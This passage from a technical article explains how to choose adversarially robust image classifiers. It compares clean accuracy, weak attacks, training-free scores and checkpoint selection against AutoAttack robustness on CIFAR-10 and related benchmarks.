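| Local search on clean accuracy | 79.6 | 69.2 | 53.3 | 47.8 |
| Local search on FGSM accuracy | 79.4 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 48.1 |
| Local search on PGD accuracy | 79.4 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 48.1 |
| Random search on clean accuracy | 77.9 | 67.6 | 52.0 | 47.0 |
| Best average robust accuracy | 79.4 | 69.2 | 53.7 | 48.2 |

Choosing a model by clean accuracy lowers its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by only 0.4 points, which is within measurement error. Replacing local search with random search lowers it by another 0.8 points, so the search method matters more here than which accuracy the search maximises. This is consistent with the correlations in the two collections, where clean and PGD rankings agree closely after adversarial training but poorly after standard training.

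### Why τ is not enough

τ gives every pair of models the same weight, but a choice depends only on the models at the top. Imagine 100 models that clean and robust accuracy rank identically, except that the ten with the highest clean accuracy come in reverse order on robust accuracy. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are discordant, so τ is 0.98. Yet the model with the highest clean accuracy is only the tenth most robust. If the robust accuracies of those ten run from 49.0% to 49.9%, this hardly matters. If they run from 40% to 58%, the selection loss is 18 points, and τ is the same in both cases.

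Choosing by clean accuracy can also select the most robust model when τ is low. If one of ten models leads on both accuracies and the other nine rank in opposite orders on the two, 9 pairs are concordant and 36 are discordant, so τ is −0.6. The model with the highest clean accuracy still has the highest robust accuracy.

Researchers who report τ should therefore also report selection loss, in percentage points. But selection loss depends on only two models, so it could change a lot if either were removed. Researchers can get a steadier estimate by drawing many random subsets of, say, ten candidates, choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy in each, and averaging the losses. The subsets should be about as large as the set an engineer would choose from, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually robust model that selecting by clean accuracy would miss.

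### A selection procedure

With only a handful of candidates, the sensible course is to run a strong attack on all of them. With dozens or hundreds, clean accuracy may save some of that work, and a small sample can show whether it will:

1. Fix the threat model and the lowest acceptable robust accuracy before looking at any results.
2. Draw a random sample of candidates from each training method and measure their robust accuracy with a strong attack such as AutoAttack.
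3. Compute τ separately for each training method, with a bootstrap interval, and again for the sampled models with the highest clean accuracy.
4. Use these results to decide whether clean accuracy may rule out candidates, and how far down the clean ranking the shortlist must go.
5. Run the strong attack on every model on the shortlist.
6. Among the models that meet the requirement, take the one with the highest clean accuracy.

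The bootstrap in step 3 estimates how much τ might have differed with another sample of models. It draws n models at random with replacement from the original n, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes τ. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. A model drawn twice forms a pair that ties on both accuracies, so τ-b is the better version here.

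Suppose a team needs a CIFAR-10 model with at least 48% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and has 60 adversarially trained candidates and 15 standardly trained ones. It samples twelve of the adversarially trained models and three of the standard ones. The three standard models have 94% to 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
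|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 46 |
| B | 88 | 51 |
| C | 87 | 49 |
| D | 86 | 52 |
| E | 84 | 47 |
| F | 82 | 45 |
| G | 80 | 44 |
| H | 77 | 42 |
| I | 74 | 40 |
| J | 71 | 38 |
| K | 66 | 35 |
| L | 60 | 31 |

The team can drop the three standard models, which fall far below the robustness requirement. Including them would give a τ-a of only 0.17 across all fifteen models and make clean accuracy look nearly useless, because of the 36 pairs that compare a standard model with an adversarially trained one. Among the other twelve models, 60 of the 66 pairs are concordant and τ is 0.82, with a bootstrap interval from about 0.4 to 1. Among the top five, however, only four of the ten pairs are concordant, and τ is −0.2.

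Clean accuracy can therefore rule out the weak candidates in this group, but it can't rank the strong ones. No sampled model below 86% clean accuracy meets the requirement. To allow for exceptions, the team shortlists every model with at least 82%. If 14 of the 48 untested models qualify, the team runs AutoAttack on those 14 and skips the other 34.

Suppose also that the only new model with higher clean accuracy than B fails the requirement, with 46% robust accuracy. The team then chooses B, which has 88% clean accuracy and 51% robust accuracy. Choosing by clean accuracy alone would probably have led to A or a similar model, which misses the requirement. A's selection loss within the sample is six points. B's selection loss is one point relative to D, but its clean accuracy is two points higher. B and D are both non-dominated, and someone who valued robustness beyond the requirement could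 reasonably prefer D.

The requirement also needs a margin. The standard error is about half a point, so B is safely above 48%, but a model measured at 48.3% would not be. Choosing among many models makes this problem worse, because some pass only by luck on the test images. A second measurement on new images corrects for that.

Testing on more images does not correct for a weak attack. AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the leading MeanSparse models on the CIFAR leaderboards by more than two points, as an attack written for that defence later showed. If the team's final choice contains anything that might disrupt gradients, the team should write an attack for that model too.

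### Weaker attacks

Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a team can use a weak attack to reject a model but not to accept one. If the team needs 48% robust accuracy, it can discard a model that scores 40% under FGSM. But a model that passes under FGSM may still fail under a stronger attack. In the search by Jung and colleagues, one network had 69.10% accuracy under FGSM and 23.18% under APGD.

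For ranking adversarially trained models, weak attacks may be good enough. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, list nine such CIFAR-10 networks with results for clean pictures, FGSM, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack. Calculating τ from their figures gives the following:

| Choice made on | τ with AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy of the chosen network | Selection loss |
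|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.28 | 47.46% | 2.51 points |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.83 | 49.97% | 0 |
| 20-step PGD accuracy | 1.00 | 49.97% | 0 |

The best network ranks first even under the one-step attack, and the ranking of all nine under PGD is the same as under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy is a much worse guide to robustness here than it was across the adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 designs. The likely reason is that all nine are strong designs, with clean accuracies between 80.9% and 86.0%, so there are no pairs that are easy to rank. With only nine networks, a τ of 0.28 is about one standard deviation from zero. Several of the designs came from searches for robustness, including the best one, which Feng and colleagues found themselves.

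A reasonable compromise would be to rank a large pool with PGD, then run AutoAttack on the leaders and a few lower-ranked models. If one of those ranks very differently under the two attacks, because of masked gradients or for some other reason, the PGD ranking is not safe to use for that pool.

### Scores computed without training

Zero-cost proxies take even less work than FGSM because they need only an untrained network. Clean accuracy is easy to measure once a network is trained, so the proxies are useful mainly for deciding which designs to train.

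Of the 15 measures that Lukasik and colleagues compared, `jacov` was the best single predictor of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It checks whether an untrained network's outputs react differently to different images, on the theory that such a network will learn to tell them apart more easily. But when used alone to predict PGD accuracy at 1/255 on new designs, it had an R² of −0.31, which is worse than predicting the average for every design. On ImageNet16-120, it explained 58% of the variation in accuracy under PGD and 64% under APGD, so its usefulness depends heavily on the dataset.

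Combining all 15 measures worked far better, and leaving out the most important one made little difference. But the combined predictor learned from about 5,170 designs that had already been trained and attacked. A team with a new set of designs would save no work this way unless far fewer examples were enough, and Lukasik and colleagues do not test how few are needed.

Feng and colleagues built a score specifically for robustness. It multiplies two quantities, both computed from the starting weights. One uses the gradients with respect to the weights to estimate how fast the network will learn. The other measures how sharply the loss gradient changes when the picture moves a little in the direction FGSM would choose:

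$$\left\lVert \frac{\nabla_x L(x + h z) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} \right\rVert$$

Here z is the FGSM direction, scaled to unit length, and h is the step size. A large value indicates strong curvature, which should make a network easier to attack.

On Jung and colleagues' standardly trained networks, the score had a τ of 0.38 with robust accuracy at ε = 0.1/255, but the correlation disappeared under stronger APGD and Square attacks. Feng and colleagues attributed this to robust accuracies near zero, and adversarially trained 223 networks to get a better test. On those networks, the score's τ was 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the best existing score they tried and −0.29 for one designed to predict clean accuracy.

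A τ of 0.33 means that the design with the better score is also the more robust one in about two thirds of pairs. That is poor for choosing between two designs but can be useful for choosing from a large pool. If the data are normally distributed, the top-scoring design out of 1,000 would on average be 1.6 standard deviations more robust than the mean, ahead of about 95% of the pool. The most robust design would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing by score would achieve about half of the possible gain.

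Feng and colleagues did this with 1,000 random designs, in about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. After adversarial training, the design they chose had the 49.97% AutoAttack accuracy in the table above. However, most of the 100 highest-scoring designs had no skip connections, and the group warns that the score may be inaccurate for these because networks without skips can be hard to train.

Among adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 designs, three of the four training-free methods that Wu and colleagues tested found networks with 47.1% or 47.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, about a point below the best, and with almost three points less clean accuracy. The fourth method's network reached 37.9% under the same attack. Another 2025 paper, *TRNAS*, reports 47.0% for the score of Feng and colleagues, with 77.9% clean accuracy. Random search on clean accuracy reached the same two figures in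 Wu and colleagues' table, but it had to look up 150 trained networks.

*TRNAS* proposes a score that measures how a network's internal activations and features respond to changes, and reports 79.6% clean and 48.1% PGD accuracy, equal to the best network in its version of the collection. The 42.7% PGD accuracy it gives for a rival method, CRoZe, looks like a misprint, because CRoZe's network has 51.4% under FGSM and the other networks in the table with similar FGSM accuracy have around 47% under PGD. These results are encouraging for screening, but choosing by clean accuracy loses only 0.4 points in this collection, so it is easy for a score to do well there.

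### Which checkpoint to keep

Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, are also candidates, and choosing among them by clean accuracy can lose as much robustness as choosing among designs that way. The last checkpoint is usually about the best in standard training, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that this is not true of adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked test pictures peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then falls, while accuracy on attacked *training* pictures keeps improving. The paper named this *robust overfitting*.

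The table gives robust accuracy under PGD in per cent, converted from the error rates they published.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The ImageNet figure for the end of training is an average over five epochs that varied widely, but the decline is still far too large to be noise. Cutting the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline, and it lowered the peak. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as stronger weight penalties and data augmentation, worked no better than keeping the best checkpoint. Only adding unlabelled images worked somewhat better, but the results then varied considerably from epoch to epoch.

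Robust overfitting can also distort comparisons between training methods. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from comparing an early checkpoint of TRADES with a late checkpoint of the other method. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, but Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from ordinary adversarial training by stopping early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

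Clean accuracy does not indicate when robust accuracy is declining, and often rises during the decline. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained one CIFAR-10 network design with three optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight updates). They reported results for the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images and for the last checkpoint. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at 8/255, in per cent.

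| Optimiser | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.60 / 45.81 | 82.37 / 41.73 |
| Muon | 78.04 / 43.86 | 85.74 / 43.68 |
| AdamW | 65.18 / 39.64 | 69.22 / 38.63 |

In every row, the later checkpoint has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint by clean accuracy would lower robust accuracy by 4.1 points with SGD but only 0.2 with Muon, whose clean accuracy would rise by almost eight points. SGD gives the most robust network at the best checkpoint, and Muon does at the last checkpoint.

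τ across the three optimisers is 1 in either column. Across all six checkpoints it is 0.33, because five of the 15 pairs are discordant, and all five match a best checkpoint with a last one. A collection of published models that mixes the two kinds will therefore show less agreement between clean and robust accuracy than one that treats every model alike.

The best checkpoint also depends on the threat model. Muon's last checkpoint was more robust than its best one to ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 (60.8% compared with 58.6%), although the network had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. A team that needed ℓ2 robustness would get higher clean accuracy and higher ℓ2 robust accuracy by keeping the last checkpoint.

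Later work suggests why clean accuracy does not reflect the decline in robust accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked the test pictures that a network classified robustly at its peak but not at the end of training. The network still labelled most of them correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them collapsed as ε grew. Most of these pictures had stayed on the right side of the decision boundary, but the boundary had moved closer to them. This fits a finding in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) that robust overfitting was mild when the network trained at ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger ε.

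One-step adversarial training can fail much more abruptly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a network trained against FGSM whose accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Clean accuracy kept rising and the network still resisted FGSM, so choosing a checkpoint by either measure would have selected a network with almost no robustness to PGD. A running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse, so a team that saves one can fall back on it.

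The remedy is to attack held-out images during training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) follows a routine that is now common. It runs PGD on a validation set after every epoch, keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, and tests only the final models with APGD and AutoAttack. The validation set can be fairly small. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect the eight-point fall that Rice and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 but too large to distinguish neighbouring epochs. The validation set should not overlap with the test set. Rice and colleagues picked their best figures using the test set, which makes those figures look slightly too high.

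Some training methods may make the choice of checkpoint less important. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA-AT, which changes the objective of the attack used in training, avoids robust overfitting. With early stopping, it performed about as well as the alternatives, and its advantage appeared only at the last checkpoint. A team that already validates with PGD would therefore gain mostly convenience.

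### Tuning the training settings

Adversarial training settings also affect robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that slightly different values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, could change robust accuracy significantly. Two values were in common use, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and many papers had compared methods without using the same value for each. If one model was carefully tuned and another was trained with default settings, their ranking is weak evidence about which design is more robust.

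The optimiser comparison by Yan and colleagues may have this problem. The paper gives a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for all its convolutional networks. AdamW normally needs a far smaller value, so if it was also trained at 1.0, the learning rate may explain its poor results.

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, varied a few important settings together and found that robustness depended on them in a complicated way, with no combination that was best everywhere. They therefore used an automatic search to find settings that maximise robustness while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within a fixed limit. The procedure above does the reverse, fixing robust accuracy and maximising clean accuracy. Their approach suits a service that needs a minimum accuracy for ordinary users, while the procedure above suits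 one with a definite security requirement.

The attacker's methods also matter when choosing training settings. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) studies attackers who can't see the model's weights and either build their attack on a different model or send the target many queries. It notes that practitioners have had little guidance on choosing settings to defend against such attackers. One starting point is the theory that a higher learning rate relative to the batch size (the number of pictures per update) tends to produce flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights matter less, and that these tend to have smoother decision boundaries.

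Every combination of settings and every checkpoint adds a candidate, so a single design can easily produce hundreds. The team can compare them all on the validation images with PGD, and should then run AutoAttack on the test set only for the few that remain. If the team used the test set to choose among hundreds, luck would inflate the winner's robust accuracy by an unknown amount.
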